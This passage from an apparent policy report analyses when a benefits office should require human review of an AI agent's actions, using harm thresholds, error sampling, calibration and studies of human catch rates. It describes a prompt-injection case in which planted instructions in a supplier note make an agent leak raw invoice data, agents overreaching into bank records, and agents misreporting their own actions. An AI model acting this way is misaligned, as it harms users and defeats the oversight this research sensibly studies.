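Suppose the agent wrongly pauses a recipient's $1,000 monthly payment. In the first two months, the recipient pays $300 in fees and interest. There is also a 5 percent chance of an eviction that costs $10,000, which adds $500 on average. If the recipient complains successfully, the office restores the missed payments after two months. If nobody corrects the error, the recipient loses six payments before reapplying. With an 80 percent chance of correction, the expected harm is $300 + $500 + 20 percent of $6,000, or $2,000.

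In the second example, the agent wrongly garnishes a worker's wages to collect a $9,000 debt. The worker sees the smaller paycheck immediately, but may have missed the original notice and the deadline to appeal, so the chance of correction is only 30 percent. The lasting damage is also larger, because the employer now knows about the supposed debt. All of these figures are invented. The thresholds use the review costs and the 60 percent catch rate from the earlier worked example.

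| | Paused payment | Garnished wage |
|---|---|---|
| Hardship while waiting (h) | $300 | $700 |
| Lasting damage (r) | $500 | $1,000 |
| Loss a correction would restore (m) | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Chance of correction (q) | 80% | 30% |
| Expected harm (L) | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Review threshold | 3.7% | 0.9% |

In both examples, uncorrected errors account for most of the expected harm. If the office corrected every wrong pause, the expected harm would fall to $800 and the threshold would rise to about 9 percent. If it corrected only 40 percent, the threshold would be 1.7 percent. An agent that is wrong in 5 percent of cases needs a caseworker to check its pauses first unless the office corrects at least 89 percent of the errors later. An office that has never reviewed cases without an appeal can't reliably tell whether it meets that standard.

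Delay also increases the harm. If the office takes six months instead of two to correct a wrong pause, the fees and interest might come to $900 and the chance of eviction might rise to 20 percent. The expected harm would then be $4,100, and the threshold would fall to 1.8 percent.

The office can also reduce the harm without adding a reviewer. If it gave workers a new chance to appeal when the first deduction appeared on their paycheck, the probability of correcting a wrong garnishment might rise from 30 to 90 percent. The expected harm would then drop from $8,000 to $2,600. Prior review would still prevent some of the $1,700 in hardship and lasting damage that remains even when a refund is guaranteed.

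### How often agents take irreversible actions

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that agents made through its developer API and had its model Claude label them. About 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

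If 0.8 percent were typical, an office could send every irreversible action to a person and still let its agent do more than 99 percent of its work without review. But nearly half of the calls involved software engineering, and a coding agent may edit files many times in one job, so such jobs carry extra weight in the sample. An agent that mostly sends messages to people receiving benefits would have a much higher share of irreversible calls. Anthropic's example also concerns what the system can undo, so the 0.8 percent may leave out actions like pausing a payment.

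The three percentages do not show whether people were watching the irreversible actions. About 27 percent of all calls appeared to have no human involved, which is more than enough to include every irreversible one. Human involvement also appeared less often in harder work, in 67 percent of calls on highly complex tasks compared with 87 percent on the simplest ones.

Anthropic acknowledges several limits of the data, which covers one provider over a few months in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human oversight as upper bounds, though customers might also review actions later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. It also could not link the calls into full sessions, so it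 could not see how an agent's actions combined over time.

*How are AI Agents used?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, covers more of the market than Anthropic's study but does not measure reversibility. It examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those 16 months, tools that change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27 to 65 percent of usage. Most served medium-stakes tasks, but some could make financial transactions. The data in both studies end in early 2026, and if the trend has continued, irreversible actions may now be more common than Anthropic found.

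### Reversible steps that add up

Reviewing an agent's actions one at a time can miss a serious loss. An agent in the benefits office might misread a form and change a recipient's address, mail a questionnaire there, record that no answer came, and close the case. A caseworker could reverse each step in seconds on the day the agent takes it. Thirty days later, the deadline to appeal passes and the recipient loses the right to contest the decision, even though the agent has done nothing further. A reviewer who sees only the last step, closing the case of someone who did not reply, might approve it.

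*POLAR* works backward through a sequence of actions to produce a hard stop and a running total of the loss that the agent could not undo. The benefits office could keep a similar total for each recipient and send the case to a caseworker when the total passes a limit. The office should also update the expected harm over time, because a recipient may owe a late fee after the first missed payment but lose their apartment after the third. A caseworker should therefore look at the case before the second payment is due.

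*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns of actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous" and recommends several layers of limits, including caps on spending and on how often an agent may use a tool. An agent that may deduct up to $500 at a time without approval could still take $2,000 from one family in five deductions of $400, so the office also needs to cap the total per family. Caps limit harm even if the office misjudges the agent's error rate, but strict caps also block legitimate work.

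### People who never dealt with the agent

Powell's majority opinion in *Mathews* mentioned relatives mainly as a source of income that could support the worker during the wait, while Brennan's dissent mentioned that Eldridge's wife and children had lost their beds. In *Loudermill*, Marshall made a point like Brennan's by quoting his own earlier dissent, which warned that a wrongful dismissal could interrupt a child's education or cause a family to lose its home.

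The most serious example among the automated systems is the Dutch one, where children of accused parents went into foster care although nobody had accused the children. Landlords, employers and day care centers can also lose money when an agency wrongly stops a payment or garnishes a wage.

An agency normally sends both its notice and any refund to the recipient, so other people's losses belong in r, the damage that a correction does not repair. If a wrong pause costs the landlord and the rest of the household a total of another $1,000, the expected harm rises from $2,000 to $3,000, and the review threshold falls from 3.7 to 2.5 percent. These losses are hard to estimate because the people affected have no case file. An office could start by asking a sample of wrongly paused recipients how the pause affected their households.

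An agency that acts too slowly can also hurt outsiders. Bork estimated that continuing benefits until a hearing would leave the government with $23 million a year in unrecovered overpayments, though he thought some of that money might come back. Powell worried that such costs would fall on other claimants. If an AI agent has to wait for a caseworker before it blocks a thief from changing a recipient's bank details, the next payment may go to the thief, and the office may never recover it.

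## How can an agent's error rate be known before it acts?

The review threshold is useful only if the benefits office can estimate how often its agent's proposals are wrong. The easiest evidence to get is the office's own appeals, since each one ends with a decision on whether the office made a mistake. The Supreme Court had such figures in *Mathews*, but it could learn little from them about the people who had not appealed.

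### People who do not appeal

The parties in *Mathews* cited reversal rates of 58.6 and 3.3 percent. In a footnote, Justice Powell gave a third rate, 12.2 percent, which is the number of successful appeals at all stages divided by the number of agency decisions against workers, appealed or not. The 3.3 percent rate left out successful appeals at the first stage.

Suppose the office's agent pauses 1,000 payments and 50 of the pauses are wrong. Of the 50 people affected, 33 appeal and win. Another 23 people appeal correct pauses and lose. The success rate on appeal is then 59 percent, and the office reverses 3.3 percent of all pauses. These are almost exactly the two rates in *Mathews*, but neither matches the true error rate of 5 percent.

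Now suppose that 200 of the pauses are wrong, but still only 33 of the people affected by them appeal. The office sees the same two figures, even though its agent is wrong 20 percent of the time. It cannot tell these situations apart by analyzing the appeals, so it has to investigate some of the cases that nobody appealed, as Michigan eventually did with MiDAS.

Appeals can also bring in facts that the agency never had. In fiscal 1973, doctors examined the worker again in 30 to 40 percent of appealed disability cases, so some reversals probably depended on new medical evidence. Those workers still lost income, but an official who reread the original file before benefits stopped might not have seen anything wrong. An office should therefore record whether each error was visible in the file, because a caseworker who only reads the file can't prevent errors that weren't.

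### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

Test results from a software vendor can mislead for a different reason. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a fraud detector catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and clears 95 percent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Cleared | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
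| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

About 85 percent of the flags are wrong. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so the detector flags far more honest claims than fraudulent ones even though it wrongly flags only 5 percent of the honest claims. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the detector as 95 percent accurate, because it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly.

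The threshold formula needs the share of proposed actions that are wrong, which here is 85 percent, and not the 5 percent of honest claims that the detector flags. If the agent paused a payment for every flag, the error rate would be far above the 3.7 percent threshold in the worked example. To get below that threshold, the detector would have to clear about 99.97 percent of honest claims. (Michigan reversed a similar share of MiDAS's computer-only findings, but those errors came largely from bad rules, so the match is a coincidence.)

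The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common fraud is. According to Gilman, criminals stole an estimated 11 to 15 percent of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. That estimate measures dollars, not claims, but if 11 percent of claims were fraudulent, only 31 percent of the detector's flags would be wrong. If fraud then fell back to 1 percent of claims, 85 percent of flags would be wrong, without any change in the software. An office that tested its agent during a wave of fraud would therefore underestimate the share of its later flags that fall on honest people.

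A second test can reduce the share of flags that are wrong. If the office ran every flagged claim through another test that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, 810 fraudulent claims and about 250 honest ones would remain flagged, and 23 percent of those flags would be wrong. A second test that used the same faulty wage records would repeat many of the first one's errors.

### Evaluation as part of due process

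*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agency that adopts AI without measuring its errors probably violates the Constitution. The argument starts from the second *Mathews* factor, the risk of erroneous deprivation, which a court cannot weigh if nobody knows how large it is. Without measurement, the agency also cannot tell whether its software or its staff make more mistakes. Testing would also stop an agency from adopting a system that increased the number of errors, so the paper treats evaluation as a safeguard in itself, as well as a source of evidence about other safeguards.

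Ho and colleagues trace this view to *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), an article by the law professor Jerry Mashaw. Mashaw wanted agencies to ensure accuracy by managing the quality of all their decisions, whereas courts concentrated on the rights of people who challenged a decision. An appeal may correct one person's case, but the agency rarely learns from it why the mistake happened or how many other people were affected.

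The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, had given similar advice three years before *Mathews*. In *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973), ACUS urged agencies to develop measures of accuracy, timeliness and fairness, apply them continuously, and use the results to improve. It asked for statistics broken down by type of case and stage of the process, so that managers could see where errors arose. It also asked agencies to examine whether a claimant's money, social status or access to help affected the outcome.

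The argument goes further than current law. Powell decided *Mathews* without a reliable error rate, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the major cases have not required agencies to test whole systems. They also write that a Michigan court found the state's use of untested automation unconstitutional, but the 2022 *Bauserman* decision they cite only allowed the lawsuit to continue. The argument is stronger as advice to a designer. Although a judge can decide that a process is unfair without any figures, as the federal judge in Houston showed, an office that wants to apply a numerical threshold to an error rate has to measure that rate first.

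Critics might object that agencies rarely measure their employees' errors either. If only AI has to pass a test, an agency may keep an understaffed and inaccurate process because changing it is too much trouble. Ho and colleagues take this seriously, and cite Missouri's food stamp call center as a process that failed without AI. They propose fitting the evaluation to the stakes. Software that digitizes documents may need only a basic accuracy test and occasional spot checks. A system that decides claims on its own needs tests for bias, field experiments, and people who regularly compare its decisions with a benchmark. They would also let agencies run small pilots without a full evaluation beforehand, and measure human performance during the pilot if nobody had already.

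The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has measured the accuracy of a similar service for decades. It began answering taxpayers' questions by telephone in 1974, and in 1978 a congressional committee asked Congress's auditors to test the service. Their first, small test found that the IRS answered about 96 percent of calls and gave correct answers to 87 percent of questions, but to only 79 percent of the harder questions that staff passed to a specialist. The IRS disputed the auditors' methods and in 1988 set up its own test calls, which the auditors later judged reliable. By 2023 the IRS reported 90.4 percent accuracy on tax law questions.

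The IRS also tried software that guided its staff through the questions to ask a caller. Early results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy, but the IRS had not checked whether staff were using the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to pay for more until the IRS had tested it further. The benefits office could make the same mistake if it credited its agent with improvements that had other causes.

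### The value of fixing an error once

A safeguard can be worth its cost across a whole system even if it looks too expensive in a single case. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) considers a person who loses benefits because of an automated decision and wants an expert to examine the code. A court applying *Mathews* would probably refuse, because the expert would cost more than the person's benefits were worth. But if the expert found a faulty rule, programmers could correct it for everyone at almost no further cost. By looking only at this person's case, the court would count the full cost of the expert but only a tiny fraction of the benefit.

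Citron contrasts this with *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which the Supreme Court declined to require full hearings for students facing short suspensions. Hearings for the nine students in the case would not have cost much, but schools would have had to pay for one every time they suspended a student. The cost of having an expert examine software does not recur in the same way.

In a hypothetical example, an expert charges $50,000 and finds a rule that wrongly pauses payments for 1 percent of an office's 100,000 recipients. If each wrong pause does $2,000 of harm, the expert's work prevents $2 million of harm, although the harm to any one recipient would not have justified the fee. Many examinations would find nothing, but even if the chance of finding such a rule were only 1 in 20, the expected benefit would be $100,000, twice the fee.

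Citron wrote about software with fixed rules. If an office corrects an AI agent by rewriting its instructions, the new wording may also change how it handles other cases. The office then has to test the agent again, so the correction takes more work than Citron assumed. That work may still be worthwhile if the correction applies to thousands of cases.

Citron also points out that agencies tend to look for only one kind of error. Officials will study why screening software missed a terrorist who boarded a plane, but they probably won't study why it flagged a four-year-old. A benefits office would repeat this pattern if it investigated every fraudulent claim its agent paid but never checked the payments the agent paused.

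Measuring errors may also affect an agency's legal position. A later remedy may be enough for random and unauthorized acts, but Citron argues that programming mistakes do not count as such acts because they happen so often that agencies should expect them. An agency that had measured its agent's error rate would find it even harder to say that it could not have planned for a mistake.

### How often people are wrong

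Even a 10 percent error rate could be an improvement on caseworkers' own. Ho and colleagues recommend comparing AI with the human process it would replace, rather than with perfection or a vendor's promises. The comparison depends heavily on what each error rate measures.

In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), for example, 44 percent of denials are incorrect, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The federal Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP, defines the figure differently. Its *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that states made at least one error in 44.5 percent of the cases in which they denied, terminated or suspended benefits in fiscal 2023. These errors include unclear notices, late notices and missed procedural steps as well as wrong decisions.

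The decision was inaccurate in 17 percent of cases, and in another 2 percent FNS lists the result as "insufficient." Other errors also matter. In 7 percent of cases, for example, the state sent no notice, which could prevent someone from appealing. But an office comparing its agent's decisions with those of caseworkers should use the 17 percent. An agent that wrongly denied benefits in 25 percent of its denials would be clearly worse than caseworkers by that measure, yet it would look much better than them if the office used the rate for all errors.

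A national figure also hides large differences between states. FNS's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024) lists each state's combined rate, which ranges from 9.34 percent in South Dakota to 87.10 percent in Alaska. An agent that would greatly reduce errors in one state might increase them in another, so an office needs a baseline from its own cases.

Other programs have high error rates too. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate of 20 to 40 percent for the Labor Department's workers' compensation system. In other places nobody has measured accuracy. Ho and colleagues report that no comprehensive system checks whether government offices give callers the right answers. They also report that when researchers made 2,000 calls to these offices in 2021, fewer than 40 percent of the calls to unemployment agencies reached a live person.

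Even a good baseline doesn't determine whether an action needs prior review. Suppose caseworkers wrongly pause payments in 17 percent of cases and the agent does so in 8 percent. Replacing the caseworkers would prevent many errors, but 8 percent is above the 3.7 percent threshold. Whether a caseworker should check the agent's pauses depends on how many of the agent's mistakes the caseworker would notice, and the caseworker's own error rate doesn't measure that.

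### Trying the agent before giving it power

The office can let the agent work for a few months without access to the payment system. The agent records which payments it would pause, and caseworkers decide every case without seeing its proposals. Investigators then take a random sample of the proposed pauses and contact the recipients and employers to find out which pauses would have been right.

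Comparing the agent's proposals with the caseworkers' decisions would be cheaper but less informative. If caseworkers are wrong in 17 percent of cases, a perfect agent would appear to be wrong in those cases, while an agent that copied all their mistakes would appear to make none. The agent and the caseworkers also have to be tested under the same conditions. In a Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues found that an AI system's work was better than past records but no better than that of staff working without it in the same test.

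The investigators also need good records. Citron describes a Colorado benefits system that kept no history of the facts and rules behind its decisions. It could not list the people whose benefits it had ended, so an auditor could not have drawn a random sample of them.

### When to trust the agent's confidence

To send only the doubtful pauses to a caseworker, the office needs an estimate of the chance of error for each pause as well as an average error rate. The easiest way to get one is to ask the agent how confident it is. The office can use the answer only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that when it reports a 5 percent chance of error for a group of pauses, about 5 percent of them turn out to be wrong.

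In the earlier example, 800 pauses each had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and 200 each had a 21 percent chance. If the agent reports these figures accurately, the office can let it make the first 800 without review, and about 8 people will suffer a wrong pause. If the true error rate in that group is 6 percent, about 48 people will. At $2,000 per wrong pause, the harm rises from $16,000 to $96,000, and the office could not detect the increase from the agent's reports.

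To be useful, an agent's error estimates must be calibrated and must also be higher for the pauses that are more likely to be wrong. If 5 percent of an agent's pauses were wrong and it reported a 5 percent chance of error for every pause, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the office could not use its reports to choose which pauses to review.

The office should not accept an agent's stated confidence without checking it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave their models the accuracy figure in the prompt, which a benefits office could not do. The *AgentAbstain* tests also showed that agents can misreport even what they have already done.

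An office can test calibration by grouping proposed pauses by the chance of error the agent reports and investigating a random sample from each group. If 6 percent of the sampled pauses in the "1 percent" group are wrong, the office can treat a reported 1 percent as 6 percent. This requires a stable relationship between what the agent reports and how often it is wrong, but the agent does not have to understand its own accuracy.

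### Errors that build up within a case

An agent may take 20 steps to handle one case, such as opening documents, extracting dates, looking up an employer and comparing wages. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will finish 82 percent of cases without an error. To reach 95 percent, it would need to get about 99.7 percent of steps right.

Actual results can be better or worse than this calculation suggests. Some agents notice and correct their mistakes, and some mistakes do not affect the outcome. But an early mistake can make later ones almost certain. If the agent misreads the date on which someone lost a job, every later comparison may agree with the wrong date, and the file will look consistent. The office should therefore measure how often the agent reaches the right result in whole cases, rather than estimate it from the agent's accuracy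 on single steps.

### What 300 clean cases can show

Suppose investigators check 300 randomly chosen pauses and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. With a 1 percent error rate and 300 cases, that chance is about 4.9 percent. A higher error rate would make a clean sample less likely, so the office can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent, though it may not be zero.

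Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. The office needs about 80 clean cases to show that the rate is below the 3.7 percent threshold for a pause, and about 320 to show that it is below the 0.9 percent threshold for the clawback.

The limit is higher if the investigators find errors.

| Errors found in 300 cases | Error rate in the sample | Upper limit with 95 percent confidence |
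|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

With five errors or fewer, the office could let the agent pause payments without prior review. With six, it could not yet rule out an error rate above the threshold, although the best estimate would be only 2 percent. It could then check more cases or keep having caseworkers review pauses beforehand.

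The sample has to consist of the type of action the office is deciding about. If investigators check 300 actions of all kinds and 2 percent are pauses, they will see about six pauses. Even if all six are correct, that result is consistent with an error rate for pauses as high as 39 percent. The same problem affects small groups of recipients, such as people who are self-employed or whose documents are in another language. An agent could make many errors in their cases without raising the overall rate much.

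The calculation also assumes that the investigators notice every error. If they notice only 60 percent, finding no errors in 300 cases gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 1.7 percent, not 1 percent.

Agencies have failed to meet these conditions before. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the veterans' agency did not have reliable figures on how accurately it processed claims. Regional offices did not choose cases at random and let staff check their own claim decisions for errors, and headquarters did too little to verify the results. A vendor that selects the test cases for its own agent and grades the answers would have a similar conflict of interest.

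Even careful checks may not reduce errors. At the board that hears veterans' appeals, a quality team reviewed draft decisions and wrote to judges about legal errors so the judges could correct them before issuing the decisions. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 and found that this review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They concluded that the cause was probably the program's design, because meeting the board's target for "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. If a benefits office rewards its staff or vendor for a low measured error rate, that rate may fall without decisions improving.

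### One model in every case

Unlike fifty caseworkers, who make many different mistakes, an AI agent uses the same model and instructions in every case. If it misreads one pay stub from a large employer, it will probably misread that employer's other pay stubs too.

Suppose the agent pauses 1,000 payments a month and makes an average of 10 mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated, almost every month will have fewer than 20. If they share a cause, the agent might make none for nine months and 100 in the tenth, when an employer changes its payroll format. A random sample from the first nine months would correctly show no mistakes, but the office would be wrong to expect the same in the tenth.

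A sample from too few sources is also weaker, because errors from the same source tend to repeat. If the 300 test cases involve only 10 employers, and the agent reads each employer's records either all correctly or all wrongly, the office has in effect tested only 10 formats. Ten correct results are compatible with the agent misreading up to 26 percent of formats. The office should spread its test cases over many employers, regions and types of claim, and send a caseworker any case involving something the agent did not encounter in testing.

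Related errors are at least easier to trace. Once investigators find one misread pay stub, they can search for every other case involving that employer and correct them together.

### What happens when the model changes

The error limit from a sample applies only to the agent the office tested, including its model, instructions, tools and data. If the vendor replaces the model, the limit from the 300 clean cases no longer applies, because the new model may make mistakes that the old one did not, even if it is better on average.

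The office can keep the 300 investigated cases and run the new version on them. This takes little work because the office already knows the right answers. If the new version also makes no mistakes, the 1 percent limit applies to it as well, provided the cases still resemble current ones and nobody used them to adjust the new version. To guard against both problems, the office should add recent cases and keep some of them secret from the vendor.

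Testing many versions of an agent can produce a misleading pass. A version with a 1 percent error rate has about a 5 percent chance of handling 300 cases without a mistake. If the vendor tries 20 such versions on different samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 percent. The office should therefore ask how many versions failed, and test the one that passed on a fresh sample.

Ho and colleagues note that federal purchasing guidance encourages agencies to require vendors to restore the previous version when a new version performs poorly. This works only if the vendor still offers the old version and the agency learns of the update in time. A contract can require notice before each update and let the agency keep the tested version until the new one passes testing.

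Frequent model updates limit how low an error rate an office can demonstrate. If the vendor changes the model every month and the office investigates 100 new pauses for each version, then even if it finds no errors, it can only show that the error rate is below about 3 percent. That is low enough for the agent to pause payments without prior review, but not to collect an $8,000 debt, which requires a rate below 0.9 percent. The office would have to investigate about three times as many cases each month, keep each version for longer, or have a caseworker approve every clawback.

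## How many errors does a human reviewer catch?

The worked example assumed that a caseworker catches 60 percent of the agent's wrong pauses. No published study appears to have measured this rate for benefits staff who review an AI agent's decisions. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers approved an agent's actions and from studies of doctors who received wrong advice from software. The results vary widely and depend heavily on what the reviewer could see.

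### People approving an agent's actions

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed during office tasks. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the proposals broke a restriction the user had set at the start. In one case, the user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals from a set of invoices. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains planted instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only the request cannot tell that it breaks the rule.

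The volunteers used one of four screens, with 20 people assigned to each.

| What the reviewer saw | Wrong actions stopped | Right actions stopped | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

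Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing it better may also have helped, but the groups were too small to rule out no effect.

Better information also led people to reject more correct actions. This would matter in a benefits office, where most of the agent's proposals are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed pauses are wrong. A caseworker who performed like the first group would stop about 23 wrong pauses and 79 correct ones, and one who performed like the last group would stop 38 wrong pauses and 135 correct ones. With the costs in the worked example, reviewing all 1,000 pauses would lose the office about $6,000 in the first case and save it about $14,000 in the second.

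Real caseworkers would probably stop fewer actions of both kinds, because a volunteer who sees violations in half of cases has good reason to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues expect that when violations are rare, the main danger is that people get used to approving.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the person had asked for, including attempts to read the person's bank transactions and to post publicly that they were traveling.

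People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and spent about eight seconds on each action, on average. The catch rate depends on what counts as an error. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a step outside the task that many people might welcome. If the phone call were excluded, the catch rate would be about 68 percent.

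A second group saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged, which were all seven cases of overreach and three other actions. Each person therefore answered 10 prompts instead of 18, but the group still blocked only 53.9 percent of the overreach. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful here, although a session of about 11 minutes may be too short to tire anyone.

A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked about 40 percent of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. So an office that lets its staff set such rules should not assume that "ask" will work as a limit.

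Both experiments tested quick decisions. The worked example allows $30 of staff time per review, which pays for 40 minutes at $45 an hour. A caseworker could use that time to read the file and call an employer, and might catch far more errors than the volunteers did.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people act on wrong advice from automated systems and overlook problems the systems fail to flag. A benefits office that sends caseworkers only the doubtful pauses should expect both errors, since staff may agree too easily with the agent in the cases they see and assume that the rest are fine.

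The report also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. An office creates the same problem if a caseworker can approve a pause with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it.

Wrong AI suggestions can also strongly affect doctors' judgments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on medical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The researchers simulated an AI product that suggested a rating for each image, and the radiologists believed it was real. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct,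 but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent.

Supporting evidence can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without help from a language model, and the help raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But they resisted wrong advice 92 percent of the time when it had no citation and only 35 percent when it had one. Citations also made the physicians much more likely to accept correct advice, so hiding them would not clearly be better. If the benefits agent attaches a pay stub to each proposed pause, the caseworker should check that the pay stub belongs to the right person and covers the right weeks.

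*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure for medical experts who estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in only 7 percent of assessments. However, that rate is 38 cases divided by all 560 assessments, including those in which the advice was right. If, for example, the expert had been right and the software wrong in 100 assessments, the experts would have abandoned a correct judgment in 38 percent of them. The 7 percent therefore cannot be converted into a catch rate, and it is little evidence of whether these experts resisted wrong advice better than the radiologists did.

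The problem may be smaller than some of the research suggests. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing realistic versions of their own work showed a much weaker effect or none. This is encouraging for caseworkers, although the radiologists were also experts doing realistic work in their own field.

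### The Colorado trial

The closest study of benefits staff is a trial that Magesh and colleagues ran with Colorado's labor department. Eight adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims, wrote follow-up questions for a sample of 200 past claims. For instance, if a worker had mentioned safety concerns as a reason for quitting, the adjudicator might ask what had happened and whether the employer knew. Each adjudicator used an AI drafting tool in alternating weeks. They produced 788 drafts, and the department's quality reviewers made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

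The tool saved an average of 4 seconds per draft. If the tool made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 80 percent of the time (p = 0.8). It did not measurably improve quality either (p = 0.37). All eight adjudicators still found the tool useful, and half thought it saved them time, so an office should not rely on staff opinions to judge whether such a tool works.

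The reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions Colorado originally sent, by 54 to 31 percent, with the rest tied. This result comes from only 90 comparisons and could be due to chance (p = 0.1). The reviewers also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool to the original ones, by 56 to 26 percent. These adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or taken more care because they were in a trial and had no backlog to clear.

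The trial tested whether a model could help adjudicators write questions, not whether they could review an agent's decisions, so it provides no catch rate. But it offers some evidence about automation bias. The adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time, and the reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. An adjudicator has to read a draft to edit it, but a caseworker can approve a pause without opening the file.

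The editing also took up the time the tool should have saved, especially in complex cases. If careful checking takes about as long as doing the work, an office that buys an agent to save staff time may save it only where caseworkers check less carefully or not at all.

### What a 93 percent acceptance rate shows

Software developers have more practice than benefits staff at approving an agent's actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic links frequent requests to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

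The acceptance rate alone cannot show whether that has happened. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 70 are wrong. A perfect reviewer refuses exactly those 70, so the acceptance rate is 93 percent and the catch rate is 100 percent. A reviewer who refuses 70 actions at random has the same acceptance rate but catches only about five of the wrong ones, or 7 percent.

A lower acceptance rate doesn't guarantee good review either. In both experiments on agent actions, people who saw ordinary approval prompts accepted about 73 percent of requests. They still let through 40 percent of the wrong actions in one experiment and 55 percent in the other.

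Other evidence suggests that many developers approve without much thought. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents that work on users' files. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

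Experienced users rely less on approving each action. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 to 9 percent of turns, where a turn is the work Claude Code does before it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

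This is plausible, but the data do not show how many errors these users catch. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). In another 17 percent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who keep using the product for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

The new approach may not suit a benefits office, even if it works well for programmers. Programmers can usually restore a file after a bad edit, but a benefits office that wrongly pauses a payment may restart it too late.

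### Software as the approver

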